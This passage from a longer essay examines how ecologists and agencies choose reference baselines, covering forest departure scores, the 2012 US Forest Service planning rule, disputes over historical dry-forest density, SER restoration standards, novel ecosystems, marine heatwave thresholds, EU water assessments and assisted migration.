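An early version of LANDFIRE, the US programme that maps departure nationwide, based its historical range on the years 1600 to 1900. Keane and colleagues say the years 1000 to 1600 might give an entirely different range, because the climate was different. Suppose more frequent fires in the earlier period produced an average of 40% young, 40% middle-aged and 20% old forest. Today's forest, at 60%, 30% and 10%, would then have a similarity of 80 and a departure of 20, which is low instead of moderate.

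The end of the period is just as debatable. Researchers have dated the start of European-American influence on western fires anywhere from the late eighteenth century, when fur traders arrived, to the 1930s, when the Forest Service began trying to put out every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Including years of firefighting in the reference would make fires look naturally rarer and more severe.

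The map's boundaries can change the score even more. Suppose today's landscape consists of two equal halves, one of which has just burned completely.

| Area | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned half | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Unburned half | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Both halves | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The burned half, assessed alone, has a high departure, and the neighbour's half has a low one. Neither result shows that anything is wrong, since large fires have always left some areas entirely young. One national assessment nevertheless scored squares of 1 km², smaller than many fires. In simulations, the range of landscape composition more than doubled when the area was below 100 km². Above about 5,000 km², though, even a successful restoration project hardly changes the score. Keane and colleagues suggest assessing areas of 100 to 1,000 km², depending on the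 question.

### The 2012 planning rule

US regulations also use the range. Under the Forest Service's current planning rule, adopted in 2012, national forest plans must maintain or restore ecological integrity. The U.S. Forest Service's *Definitions National Forest planning rule April 09 2012* (2012) defines an ecosystem as having integrity when its dominant characteristics, such as composition, structure, function and connectivity, "occur within the natural range of variation" and it can withstand and recover from most disturbances.

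The two parts can conflict. A forest can have a historically normal number of trees and still fail to grow back after a fire if summers have become too dry for seedlings. The definition also does not specify a historical period. The agency's handbook for planners suggests using a period before European influence, often several centuries long, and adds that the range is a tool for assessing integrity and need not be the target.

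An earlier definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 36 CFR 219.36*, described the variation expected "in the current climatic period" without fire suppression or extensive commodity extraction. This is closer to a counterfactual baseline than to a historical one, because it describes what the forest would be like now if people had managed it differently. Such a baseline suits a changing climate better, but nobody can observe it, even in old records.

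eCFR's *Planning* (2012) shows that the 2012 rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. The U.S. Forest Service had begun revising the plan for Alaska's Tongass National Forest under the rule in February. *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, from the Forest Service's parent department, USDA, does not list revising the planning rule among the department's aims for the year. It does list repealing the 2001 Roadless Rule, which restricts road building and logging on 58.5 million acres (24 million hectares) of national forest.

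The proposal for that repeal, the U.S. Forest Service's *Special Areas; Roadless Area Conservation* (2026), argues that forest plans already address ecological integrity. But by its own figures, existing plans would allow permanent roads on about 18.2 million acres (7.4 million hectares) where the Roadless Rule forbids them. A duty to keep a forest within its historical range protects it much less than a ban on roads does, because planners can decide that a road is compatible with that range. The proposal also says that managers need access to "overgrown and fuel-loaded" forests, but researchers disagree about how dense a dry western forest has to be before it is overgrown.

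### Were the dry forests open?

On the usual account, the West's dry pine and mixed-conifer forests were once open stands of large, old trees. Frequent mild fires burned the grass and killed most saplings. Grazing, logging and firefighting then let small trees fill the gaps, and fires now climb through these small trees and kill whole stands. Much of the evidence comes from fire scars and from plots where researchers mapped old trees and stumps.

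William Baker and Mark Williams objected that these studies covered small, scattered sites. They turned to the General Land Office, whose surveyors divided the West into square-mile sections in the nineteenth century. The surveyors set a marker every half mile and recorded the species, diameter, direction and distance of a few nearby trees so that others could find the spot again. These distances contain information about density. If trees stand at random and r is the typical distance in metres from a marker to the nearest tree (strictly, the root mean square), then

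Trees per hectare = 10,000 / (πr²)

A distance of 3.6 metres implies about 246 trees per hectare and one of 7 metres about 65, so modest errors in distance can greatly change the estimated density. Baker and Williams used a more elaborate method that estimates how much ground each recorded tree occupied. They then inferred past fires from the sizes of the trees, treating an area with many small trees and few large ones as regrowth after severe fire.

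In 2012 Baker applied this method to about 400,000 hectares in Oregon's eastern Cascades. He estimated an average of 249 trees per hectare, with low density on only 13.5% of the land. Mild fire had dominated about 24% of the area, mixed fire 50% and severe fire 26%.

Keala Hagmann and colleagues reached a much lower figure in south-central Oregon, an average of roughly 60 to 70 trees per hectare. They used timber inventories from 1914 to 1922, in which crews walked long strips of the former Klamath Reservation and counted more than 400,000 conifers at least 15 cm in diameter. Baker included trees from 10 cm, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Baker and Chad Hanson replied that the timber crews had missed many trees.

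In 2014, Peter Fulé and colleagues disputed the inference about fire. They argued that tree size is a poor guide to when a stand last burned, because a small tree may be an old one that grew slowly in the shade. They added that Williams and Baker's severity classes differ from those researchers use for modern fires, so comparing the two is misleading.

Carrie Levine and colleagues tested the density method in 2017 on six mapped stands where they knew the true number of trees. Its estimates were 1.2 to 3.8 times the true density. If Baker's figure of 249 was too high by a factor in that range, the real density was between 66 and 208. The low end matches Hagmann's count, but the high end is still fairly dense, so the test weakens Baker's estimate without establishing the alternative. Baker and Williams replied in 2018 that Levine's team had not reproduced their method correctly, and cited 20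 modern tests in which they said the method had performed well.

By then Baker and Williams were also describing large regional differences. In their reconstructions, mild fire dominated in Arizona, mixed fire in Oregon and California, and severe fire in Colorado. Hagmann and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2021 and again concluded that western forests had become much denser and more prone to severe fire. Baker and colleagues replied in 2023 that the review had left out evidence against this view.

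The timber counts seem to be the better evidence on density in the Oregon pine forests, because the crews counted trees over large areas and Hagmann's team did not have to infer density from a few distances. Baker's side has a stronger point about fire, because scars record only fires that trees survived. Keane and colleagues agree that scarred trees are rarely numerous enough to describe fire across a large area, especially where fires killed whole stands. Some severe fire certainly occurred in dry forests, and the dispute is over how much there was and how large the patches were.

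The answer affects how much forest managers would thin. In this invented example, both sides assess the same landscape.

| Class | Now | Reference with mostly mild fire | Reference with mixed and severe fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open forest | 10 | 80 | 25 |
| Dense forest | 70 | 15 | 50 |
| Recently burned by severe fire | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Departure** | | **70** | **20** |

Under the first reference the departure is high, and managers would reduce dense forest from 70% of the land to 15% by thinning and regular burning. Under the second the departure is low, so managers would thin much less and let some severe fires burn. Those fires would also create habitat for animals such as the black-backed woodpecker, which feeds on beetles in burned trees. Either side could still support thinning around towns, where the purpose is to protect people and houses.

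### A guide or a destination

Landres and colleagues argue that the range should help managers understand how an ecosystem works and what is likely to happen if they change it, not serve as a plan for recreating the past. If fire scars showed that Lewis Ridge had not burned since 1880, for example, a manager would have a probable explanation for why saplings were crowding the older trees. The manager could use that to predict the next fire without trying to restore the forest of 1880.

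This is a sound defence of historical research, but it doesn't describe how agencies use the departure score. The best score is zero, which requires matching the reference. Landres and colleagues also say that managers may need to reconsider goals outside the natural range, which treats the past as more than a guide. The Forest Service's handbook is closer to their stated view, because it lets planners choose a target outside the range.

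Managers who target processes instead of conditions also face this problem. To restore fire, they have to decide how often it should burn and how many trees it should kill, and the dispute over dry forests is about those questions.

Keane and colleagues offered a more modest defence in 2009. They thought that forecasts of future forests were even less certain than reconstructions of past ones, so the historical range was the best reference until models improved. But even a well-documented range is a poor target if the forest can no longer stay within it. *Is there Potential for the Historical Range of Variability to Guide Conservation* found that land development and climate change were major obstacles to using the historical range in the Oregon Coast Range, and concluded that management there had to become a continuous process of negotiation.

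An agency can keep the measurement separate from the goal, as Carter and colleagues do when they compare land with both natural and socially desired conditions. For the forest with 60% young, 30% middle-aged and 10% old trees, it could publish the departure of 40 and set a target of 20% old forest, if that were enough for the owls that nest there. The public could then see that the target was below the historical average of 30% and ask the agency why.

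## Restoration without a recoverable past

Thinning and burning can bring some forests back towards their historical range, but many damaged places have changed too much for that. They may have lost their soil or turned salty, or introduced species may have taken over. Restoration practitioners still need a target for such places. Their main international body, the Society for Ecological Restoration (SER), has rewritten its guidance on choosing one several times since 2004.

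### From a historic trajectory to a reference model

*The SER International Primer on Ecological Restoration* (Clewell, Aronson and Winterhalder, 2004) describes restoration as an attempt to return an ecosystem to its "historic trajectory", the path along which it was developing before the damage. The ecosystem may not regain its former state, because present conditions could push it onto a different path. The reference ecosystem is a model for planning the work and later judging it, and can be one or more real places, a written description or both. The primer lists nine attributes of a restored ecosystem, including the reference's characteristic species and the ability to sustain itself. A project does not need to achieve all nine in full, provided the ecosystem is developing in the right direction.

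That is hard to check, because Clewell and colleagues admitted that nobody yet had a way to combine measurements of many traits into one trajectory for a whole ecosystem. The historic trajectory of a drained marsh is also partly a guess about how the marsh would have developed without drainage.

The first international standards from the Society for Ecological Restoration (SER), published in 2016, explicitly adopted a counterfactual baseline, the local native ecosystem as it would be "had it not been degraded". The second edition, *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration* (2019), keeps this baseline and explains how to build a "reference model". Practitioners study several similar sites with little damage, then add historical records, local knowledge and forecasts. *Establishing Reference Models for Ecological Restoration* (Comer, Eckert and Gann,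 2025) shows how to do this for a site in Colorado National Monument. The model covers six attributes (threats, physical conditions, species, structure, function and exchanges with the surroundings), and a project earns between one and five stars for each.

The reference model removes some human effects and keeps others. SER treats human-caused climate change as part of the background, but treats drainage and pollution as damage to repair. Suppose a marsh had 40 plant species before farmers drained it in 1950, and similar marshes that nobody drained have 30 today. If a drier climate eliminated six of the missing species and fertilizer runoff eliminated the other four, the reference is 34 species. In practice nobody can divide the losses this precisely, and a team that blames the climate for all ten gets an easier target of 30.

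Where a change is irreversible, the team may choose a different native ecosystem, such as a salt marsh where the sea has flooded a freshwater marsh. SER recommends small trials first if recovery is in doubt, because skilled teams have often restored sites that others had considered beyond repair. It accepts Europe's old hay meadows as references even though farmers made them, but it does not accept places that consist mainly of introduced species.

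The third edition came out in June 2026. Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026) reports that George Gann, the edition's lead author, thinks avoiding harm is no longer enough and projects must create "uplift" for biodiversity. The edition also refines the star system. Gann and his co-authors stress that the number of stars is not a grade for the project and that some sites will never reach five.

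### The argument over strictness

In *On principles and standards in ecological restoration* (2018), Higgs, Harris and colleagues objected that the 2016 edition was too rigid. They thought most of the planet could probably no longer meet its standards, so work on heavily altered land would no longer count as restoration. They also doubted the star ratings, because the edition did not define precisely where one rating ended and the next began. They warned that measurable descriptions can turn into targets. Ecologists drew up national vegetation classifications to describe what grew where, but managers now often intervene to make land match them, even where conditions are changing. Higgs and colleagues wanted SER to put broad principles first and reserve measurable standards for ecosystems that scientists understand well.

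In the letter *Keep ecological restoration open and flexible*, Higgs (2018) argued that a narrow definition of restoration gives up too much land to plantation forestry and other work with little ecological ambition.

Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *The SER Standards*, replied that the standards already rested on principles, that SER had developed them inclusively, and that the critique contained significant errors. Aronson (2018), in *Restoration science does not need redefinition*, argued that a looser definition would confuse policymakers. On this view, a system that people build for their own short-term needs may be valuable, but it is engineering or landscape design, not restoration. Higgs, Harris and colleagues, in *The evolution of Society for Ecological Restoration's principles and standards*, answered that Gann's group had still largely ignored the difference between a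 principle and a standard.

The 2019 edition took the title that Higgs's group had proposed and began with eight principles, but it kept the native reference ecosystem and the five-star rating system. Aronson seems to be right that "restoration" should be defined strictly. If a eucalyptus plantation and a recovering native forest both count as restoration, a government that has pledged to restore a million hectares will be tempted to plant eucalyptus. But a strict definition gives no guidance on what to do with land that can't meet it.

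### Historical, hybrid and novel states

In 2006, the ecologist Richard Hobbs and several colleagues proposed the category "novel ecosystem" for such land. A novel ecosystem is a self-sustaining ecosystem that people have changed and cannot practicably return to its historical state. Hobbs's group places it at one end of a scale.

| State | Condition | Is return practicable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
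| Historical | Within its past range | No return needed | Old forest with its native species |
| Hybrid | Some new species or conditions | Yes | Woods in southern Ontario with Norway maple and European buckthorn, where seeds of the earlier plants survive in the soil |
| Novel | New combination that persists without intensive management | No | Forest of introduced African tulip trees on abandoned farmland in Puerto Rico, as proponents describe it |

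The dividing line between hybrid and novel is a threshold, and Hobbs's definition allows it to be ecological, environmental or social. Let C be the lowest cost of bringing an ecosystem close enough to its historical state, and B the most that anyone will pay. One way to read the definition is that an ecosystem is novel if

C > B

If no known method can restore an ecosystem, the restoration cost C is infinite. Otherwise, whether the ecosystem is novel or hybrid depends on the budget. A lake that would cost $4 million to restore is novel if the local authority will pay only $3 million and hybrid if it will pay $5 million, even though the lake is the same in both cases.

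### The short cordgrass of San Diego Bay

A salt marsh in San Diego Bay shows how hard it can be to tell whether a place can be restored to its past state. It was built in the 1980s to compensate for damage from road construction and other works, partly to provide nesting habitat for the light-footed clapper rail, an endangered bird that nests in tall cordgrass. The ecologist Joy Zedler had worked out that the rails needed at least 100 cordgrass stems per square metre, with 30 of them taller than 90 cm.

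In 1999 Zedler and John Callaway published up to ten years of measurements from the marsh. Agreements worth millions of dollars had been based on the assumption that such sites would match natural marshes within five to ten years. The soil and grass at this marsh varied from year to year without moving steadily towards the target, and Zedler and Callaway saw little chance that the marsh would reach it soon. The sandy soil held too little nitrogen. Fertilizer made the grass taller, but the grass grew short again after researchers stopped fertilizing.

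The marsh might therefore count as novel. But it may be possible to replace the sand with finer mud, in which case the marsh is a hybrid whose restoration nobody has funded. Ten years of failure are strong evidence against the methods used, but they do little to rule out other methods.

In 2012 David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues pooled results from 621 wetlands around the world. Even a century after restoration, measures of biological structure, mainly of plants, averaged 26% below those of reference wetlands, and measures of how the wetlands stored and cycled nutrients and carbon averaged 23% below. These results are discouraging if the goal is full recovery, but the average wetland had regained about three-quarters of what the researchers measured. We can't tell from the averages whether the rest is lost for good or only slow to return.

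### Undemonstrated thresholds and a licence to damage

Moreno-Mateos later joined Carolina Murcia, James Aronson and colleagues in the main critique of Hobbs's category. *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* (2014) argued that no explicit, irreversible ecological thresholds separate novel ecosystems from hybrid or historical ones. In a 2015 essay for Ensia, Daniel Simberloff, Murcia and Aronson went further, writing that nobody had identified an ecosystem that met Hobbs's definition, because nobody had shown that any candidate would persist without people. The diagrams that proponents used to separate the three states had no numbers on their axes.

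Murcia and colleagues also objected to mixing social limits with ecological ones. *Novel ecosystems and policy-making* defends the mixture on the grounds that people's values and institutions influence which path an ecosystem takes. That is true, but managers can still report the two kinds of limit separately. A new donor should be discouraged if managers know of no way to remove a weed, but not if they just won't pay to remove it.

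The critics also worried that the novel ecosystem concept could be misused. They reported that a sugarcane grower in Colombia had illegally cleared forest to the edge of rivers, then defended this by citing the scientists behind the concept. The grower considered a new ecosystem acceptable if it provided a service. Other landowners then boycotted a government project to restore forest along the Cauca River. Simberloff and his co-authors called the label a potential "Get Out of Jail Free card" for companies that want to avoid paying for restoration.

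The critics say farms are not self-sustaining, so the sugarcane field was not a novel ecosystem and the grower was misusing the term. One case can't show how common such misuse is, but it does show that the label can do harm even where it doesn't apply. That matters to an official deciding whether to write the label into a regulation. Requiring landowners to prove that the damage is irreversible and that they did not cause it would have stopped this grower.

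Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) complained that the critique misrepresented their position and used evidence selectively. In Ensia's *Conservation is complicated and all approaches need to be on the table* (2015), a specialist in plant invasions who had published with people on both sides understood the critics' concern but found outright condemnation of the idea shortsighted. The two camps had once been closer. Aronson was a main author of the 2004 Primer, Higgs wrote its overview, and both Hobbs and Murcia commented on drafts. By the end of 2014, Hobbs was writing that traditional restoration could work alongside managing novel ecosystems.

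The critics have the stronger argument about thresholds, since Hobbs's definition includes no measurement that would settle a disputed case. But this does not show that every damaged place can be restored. A manager whose marsh is sandy and has short grass still has to choose a goal.

### Whether anything goes

Managers who give up the historical state usually turn to functions, such as storing carbon or filtering water. Desjardins, Donhauser and Barker, in *Ecological Historicity, Functional Goals, and Novelty in the Anthropocene*, call the danger of this approach the "anything goes" problem. Unlike a historical target, which covers every part of an ecosystem, a functional target covers only the functions somebody has listed. A plantation of one tree species can store a lot of carbon. A developer who has to replace a damaged forest could pick convenient indicators, such as area, plant growth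 and carbon, and ignore the rest.

Desjardins and his co-authors think the problem comes partly from treating functions as separate. In San Diego Bay, nesting habitat depended on tall grass, the grass on nitrogen, and the nitrogen on the texture of the soil, so nobody could maintain the habitat for long without the right soil. Their own example is sudden oak death, a disease that has killed an estimated 5 to 10 million trees in California. Researchers rarely found infected trees where fire had burned since 1950, but plant pathologists concentrated for years on the traits of the trees and the pathogen. They may have overlooked a lack of fire as part of the cause.

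The second mistake is to assume that different histories lead to the same result. As with Gleason's ponds, the species in a place can depend on which arrived first, and the order of arrival can affect functions too. Because of this path dependence, a manager can't always get a given function by bringing in the right species. Some outcomes are no longer reachable, and others require events in a particular order.

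Desjardins and colleagues conclude that a replacement site should match the original in how dead matter decomposes, how water moves and how often fires or floods occur, as well as in a few convenient measures. This standard would exclude most carbon plantations and, as they acknowledge, make success harder. A project with an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements has only about a 26% chance of meeting them all.

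But "equivalent" here means equivalent to the ecosystem the developer destroyed, so the requirement still uses a historical baseline for functions, though not for species. That may be a sensible compromise, but it isn't possible where the old water flow or fire pattern can't return, which is where managers most need an alternative to a historical baseline.

Path dependence limits what a manager can achieve, but it doesn't show what the manager should aim for. The sandy soil in San Diego Bay made tall cordgrass hard to grow, but that left open whether to spend more on the rails or to manage the marsh for species that do well in short grass. Path dependence can even favour a damaged state, since after a century of introduced trees, the easiest forest to maintain may be one of introduced trees.

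Desjardins and his co-authors accept that facts about function and history cannot solve the problem alone. They add an argument from virtue ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with good character and a good life. They argue that to live well, people need certain things outside themselves, including good friends and a good environment. A good environment gives people some continuity with the past, ways to fit their lives into the rest of nature, and actual access to what it offers.

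This rules out more, since a fenced plantation that stores carbon but keeps out the people who used to walk there would do badly. But suppose a town could turn an abandoned quarry into either a wood with some introduced trees or open ground for rare native bees. Both could sustain themselves, function well and give residents somewhere to go. The argument gives no way to rank them, and the residents may disagree. Without the historical target, some references are still unacceptable, but somebody has to choose among the rest. Desjardins and his co-authors may regard that as enough, since they aimed to show that some novel ecosystems are better than others, but a manager who has to order plants needs a more definite answer.

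### Whether a perfect copy would be enough

Some philosophers deny that restoration could fully succeed even if every measurement matched the reference. In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot responded to the argument that a mining company may destroy a landscape if it later puts everything back. He compared the restored landscape to a perfect forgery of a painting, which looks like the original but has a different origin. Elliot thought that part of the value of wild nature comes from its origin. Eric Katz argued in *The Big Lie* (1992) that a restored landscape is an artefact, because people designed it for their own purposes, and that restoration is another way of dominating nature.

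Andrew Light replied in 2000 that Elliot's argument mainly counts against "malicious" restoration, which people offer as an excuse for new destruction. "Benevolent" restoration repairs old damage and is more like mending a painting than forging one. SER similarly says in its 2019 standards that nobody should use the prospect of restoration to justify destroying a native ecosystem. Light also thought restoration could repair people's relationship with nature, especially when local volunteers do the work.

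Light's distinction is a good answer to anyone who would use Elliot to argue against repairing a ruined marsh, and Elliot allowed that a restored place can be worth more than a ruined one. But neither philosopher thinks that only the final state matters. If two marshes had the same species, soil, water and integrity score, Elliot would still value one that had never been mined more than one that a company had rebuilt after mining it. If volunteers had restored one of the marshes and a contractor the other, Light would see a benefit in the volunteers' restoration that a survey of the plants could not detect.

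A manager can accommodate Elliot's view by forbidding the mine, since no later work can give the rebuilt marsh the history of the untouched one. Accommodating Light's view means deciding who will do the restoration before it starts, and sometimes accepting that volunteers will work more slowly than a contractor would.

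## Climate change and moving species

Climate change can make a historical baseline unattainable even in ecosystems that nobody has drained, ploughed or polluted. A manager can keep the past climate as the reference and record a growing departure, or update the reference as the climate changes and record a much smaller one. Marine heatwaves show the effect of this choice most precisely because their definition depends only on sea surface temperature, which satellites have measured since the early 1980s.

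### When a heatwave becomes permanent

Most researchers define a marine heatwave as Alistair Hobday and colleagues proposed in 2016, as a period of at least five days when the sea surface is warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. The 90th percentile is the temperature the water exceeded on only 10% of comparable days in a reference period, usually about 30 years. Two heatwaves no more than two days apart count as one.

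Suppose daily temperatures vary around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the sea then warms by w degrees. The share of days above the old threshold becomes

1 − Φ(1.28 − w/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 0.8 °C, and the five-day minimum is ignored, the number of hot days a year is as follows.

| Warming | Fixed threshold | Threshold that rises with the average |
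|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 37 |
| 0.8 °C | 142 | 37 |
| 1.6 °C | 279 | 37 |
| 2.4 °C | 349 | 37 |

The water is equally warm in both columns, but the sea ends up in a nearly permanent heatwave when measured against the fixed threshold and shows no change when measured against the rising one.

Rosselló, Pascual and Combes (2023), in *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea*, found a similar difference between fixed and moving baselines in real data. From 2002 to 2021 the Mediterranean averaged 89.0 heatwave days a year against a fixed baseline of 1982 to 2001, and the count rose by about five days each year. Against a moving baseline of the previous 20 years, the average was 43.1 days, with no significant trend. The summer of 2003 was the most extreme on the moving baseline, but on the fixed one 2012, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018 all had more heatwave days. On the fixed baseline,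 90% of the climate models project at least 189 heatwave days a year by 2050 even if emissions fall quickly, and at least 240 if emissions keep rising.

Researchers can move a baseline in several ways. Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline matters*, distinguish five approaches.

| Baseline | Reference | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One past period, such as 1982–2011 | Species that adapt slowly |
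| Detrended | One period, after subtracting long-term warming | Separating bursts of heat from the trend |
| Shifting | The preceding 30 years, updated every year | Species that adapt quickly |
| Periodically updated | A recent 30 years, updated every decade | Forecasts for the next few years |
| Adaptation-adjusted | A threshold that rises as fast as a species is assumed to adapt | Species whose rate of adaptation is known |

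A shifting baseline doesn't remove all the warming, because the preceding 30 years were cooler than the present. In a simulation by Smith and colleagues, the share of days above a shifting threshold was about 15% in 1931 and 20% in 2100, rather than the 10% expected from the definition. Subtracting the warming trend first solves this, but it requires an estimate of the trend. If warming is accelerating, fitting a straight line leaves some of it in the data, where it looks like extra heatwaves.

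### The argument over the word

*Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt* (Amaya, Jacox and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping "marine heatwave" for events measured against a shifting baseline and using "total heat exposure" for heatwaves and long-term warming combined. It cites an official report that the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. A fisheries manager could take this to mean repeated bursts of heat, when much of it was long-term warming. The difference matters because a fleet can wait out a short heatwave in port, but may need new grounds, gear and permits if the water stays warm.

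Alex Sen Gupta and colleagues objected in *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* that a shifting baseline could give the false impression that extremes and their effects will hardly change. They argued that a fixed baseline matches the increasingly frequent and severe damage biologists have recorded.

Amaya and Sen Gupta later helped write *Baseline matters*, which left the question of terminology open and asked researchers to state which baseline they used. Smith and colleagues also looked at 100 studies near the top of an online search and found that 96 used only a fixed baseline. The choice of baseline still varies with the research question. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* (2026) removes the trend to study what sets off individual events, while *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave* keeps a fixed baseline because it concerns the heat that organisms experienced. *Parrotfish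 demonstrate little behavioural shift during marine heatwaves* uses both approaches because it was unclear which better suits the responses of animals.

The choice of baseline in a forecast of damage can also reflect an assumption about whether species adapt. *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes* (Guibourd de Luzinais, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) modelled the world's marine food webs under high emissions. With a fixed baseline, heatwaves removed a further 1.3% to 6.7% of animal biomass per degree of global warming, depending on how well species withstood heat. A moving baseline reduced the loss by an average of 3.7% per degree, largely because it assumed that communities adapt to the warming. That assumption is doubtful for whales but reasonable for microbes, which can reproduce within hours.

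Sen Gupta's side has the better case when the purpose is to judge harm, because a coral that bleaches at 30 °C still bleaches at that temperature when it becomes normal. Amaya's side is right that managers can no longer use a count stuck near 365 days to identify unusual years. Agencies can publish both counts, but the temperatures are more informative than either. WMO's *Marine Heatwaves Are Key to Tracking Climate Change* (2026) gives a record average of 21.1 °C for the sea surface outside the polar regions on 22 August 2026, a figure that needs no baseline.

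Any threshold also leaves out heat that falls just below it. *A longer, hotter reality surrounds marine heatwaves, new study finds* (W&M News, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 2,580 heatwaves in 20 US estuaries. The water was often unusually warm for weeks before and after a heatwave, and assessments that counted only the heatwave underestimated total heat exposure by more than 150% on average.

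### Rivers that no longer fit their type

European water law has a more complicated version of the same problem, because its ecological quality ratio divides what biologists observe by a reference value for that type of water. *Climate change and ecological assessment in Europe under the WFD* (Free, Poikane and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways of adjusting for climate.

One response is to reclassify the water body. A river that now dries up every summer could move from the permanent type to the temporary type, and heavier rain can turn a clear northern lake brown with dissolved plant matter, which would make it a different type. The new type has its own reference, so managers get a target they can reach. European guidance already recommends this, and *Impact of Climatic Variability on Parameters Used in Typology and Ecological Quality* (2007) suggested re-evaluating references during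 the reviews that the law requires every six years. But reclassification interrupts the record of a lake's condition, since its score can jump when the reference changes. Managers may also have to reclassify a water body repeatedly, with fewer of the original species left each time.

Another option is to keep the old reference and report how much of the shortfall is due to climate change. A river might score 0.54 (moderate), with a note that it would have scored 0.64 (good) without climate change. Free and colleagues tried this on algae in 36 lakes, comparing the hot summer of 2018 with the more ordinary one of 2017. Scores fell by about 0.1, or half a class, for lakes in regions 2.5 °C warmer than average. Comparing two summers can show the effect of hot weather, but not how much of that weather climate change caused.

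The split is also ambiguous when pressures reinforce each other. Suppose a lake would score 0.85 with neither pollution nor warming, 0.75 with pollution alone, 0.80 with warming alone and 0.55 with both. Warming lowers the score by 0.05 in a clean lake but by 0.20 in a polluted one, and both figures are correct. A government seeking an exemption would prefer to cite 0.20. Yet cutting the pollution would raise the score from 0.55 to 0.80 without any change in the climate.

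The third option is to assess climate separately, using measures such as drought or rainfall, alongside nutrients and oxygen. Free and colleagues tested whether Ireland's exceptionally wet December of 2015 had harmed river invertebrates and found no significant decline, though the water's conductivity had fallen. A climate measure could help explain why a river is not improving. But if the lowest result determined a river's class, a river could fail because of drought even if its managers had done everything they could.

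Officials from the member states were wary of all this at a workshop described by Free, Varkitzi and colleagues (2026). They wanted to know first whether a change was temporary and avoidable, or permanent and unavoidable, and they agreed that nobody should change the system without sufficient evidence. The workshop paper recommends tackling other pressures, such as nutrients and water abstraction, before adjusting any classification, and monitoring more reference sites to follow long-term trends. This caution seems right. If an agency lowers a reference too early, it may never discover that the river could have recovered, whereas keeping a reference too high for another six years mostly leads to expense and embarrassment.

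### Resist, accept or direct

The Resist-Accept-Direct framework, which the National Park Service set out in a 2020 report, gives US land agencies a broader way to decide what to do when an ecosystem is losing its earlier conditions. Managers can resist the change and try to keep or restore those conditions, accept it and let the ecosystem change without intervening, or direct it towards a new state that they prefer.

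The effort to save Hawaii's forest birds is an example of resisting the effects of climate change. Introduced mosquitoes carry avian malaria, which kills many native honeycreepers, and the birds survive mainly on high slopes too cold for the disease. As the slopes warm, the mosquitoes move higher. Since 2023, agencies on Maui have been releasing male mosquitoes with a strain of bacteria that prevents the eggs of wild females they mate with from hatching.

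On Assateague, a barrier island off Maryland and Virginia, managers largely accept change. Storms wash sand across the island and push it towards the mainland, and managers move car parks instead of building sea walls. But at the northern end, engineers add sand to replace what the jetties at Ocean City hold back. Managers are resisting only the change that the jetties cause, so in effect they are using a counterfactual baseline, the island as it would be without the jetties.

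In a red pine forest in northern Minnesota, the Forest Service and its partners are trying to direct change on some plots, where they have planted trees suited to a warmer climate, including ponderosa pine, which is not native to the state. On other plots, they are testing ways to keep the present forest.

The framework requires managers to acknowledge that doing nothing is also a decision. They still have to choose among the options, though, and "accept" can become an excuse for neglect, as critics fear "novel ecosystem" can. The options also need different measures of success. The ponderosa plots would rate lower on a score based on the historical range because they achieved what the foresters intended. An agency that resists change could reduce the risk of continuing by default if it stated in advance what would make it stop, such as a number of years without any young birds.

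### Moving a species on purpose

Assisted migration, the deliberate movement of a species or population to places where people expect it to survive a changed climate, is the most disputed way of directing change. The case for it begins with speed. A species that needs a particular temperature has to move at

speed = warming per year / change in temperature per kilometre

Warming of 0.03 °C a year moves a species' suitable climate 5 km a year across a plain where the temperature drops by 0.006 °C per kilometre towards the pole. It moves the climate only 50 metres a year up a mountainside where the temperature drops by 0.6 °C per kilometre travelled, but species there can go no higher than the summit. A tree that first sets seed at 20 years old and drops most of its seed within 100 metres advances about 5 metres a year. Occasional seeds travel much further, but a city or a wheat belt may lie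 in the way.

Ove Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2008 that conservationists should consider moving some species threatened by climate change. They proposed asking whether a species is at high risk of extinction from climate change, whether moving it is technically possible, and whether the benefits outweigh the ecological and social harm. If the risk is low, ordinary measures such as connecting habitats come first. They ruled out moves such as taking polar bears to Antarctica and favoured moves within the same broad region, where the species would encounter others it already lives alongside.

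Anthony Ricciardi and Daniel Simberloff replied in 2009 that assisted migration is not a viable strategy, because nobody can reliably predict what a species will do in a new place. Even a species moved a short distance can do harm. Red squirrels brought from mainland Canada to Newfoundland in the 1960s probably contributed to the decline of the island's crossbill, which eats the same cones. A species that is rare in its native range can also become invasive, as Monterey pine, which is native to a tiny part of California, has in several countries of the southern hemisphere.

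In 2008, Jillian Mueller and Jessica Hellmann tried to estimate the risk that relocated species would become invasive, using records of invasive species in the United States. Far fewer invaders had come from elsewhere in North America than from other continents, but those from within the continent were just as likely to do severe harm. Fish and crustaceans were the most harmful. This suggests judging proposals to move species separately for each taxonomic group, with a strong presumption against moving fish between lakes. The small number of invaders from within North America is weak evidence that the overall risk is low, because the records don't show how many species people moved within the continent without trouble, or how many they never moved.

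There have been few deliberate trials. In 1999 and 2000, Stephen Willis and colleagues released marbled white and small skipper butterflies in northern England, about 65 and 35 km beyond their northern limits, at sites chosen with a climate model. Both populations survived and spread over the next eight years. The model was therefore right about where the butterflies could live, but their survival tells us little about their effect on other insects, and neither species was in danger of extinction.

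The western swamp tortoise is in danger because the winter pools it needs near Perth in Western Australia are drying out. In 2016 researchers released 24 captive-bred juveniles at two cooler, wetter sites to the south, and found that young tortoises could grow there. The species takes about a decade or more to mature, so such a trial can't yet show whether a population will last. Its slow maturation also makes it fairly safe to try moving, since people could collect the tortoises again long before they became numerous.

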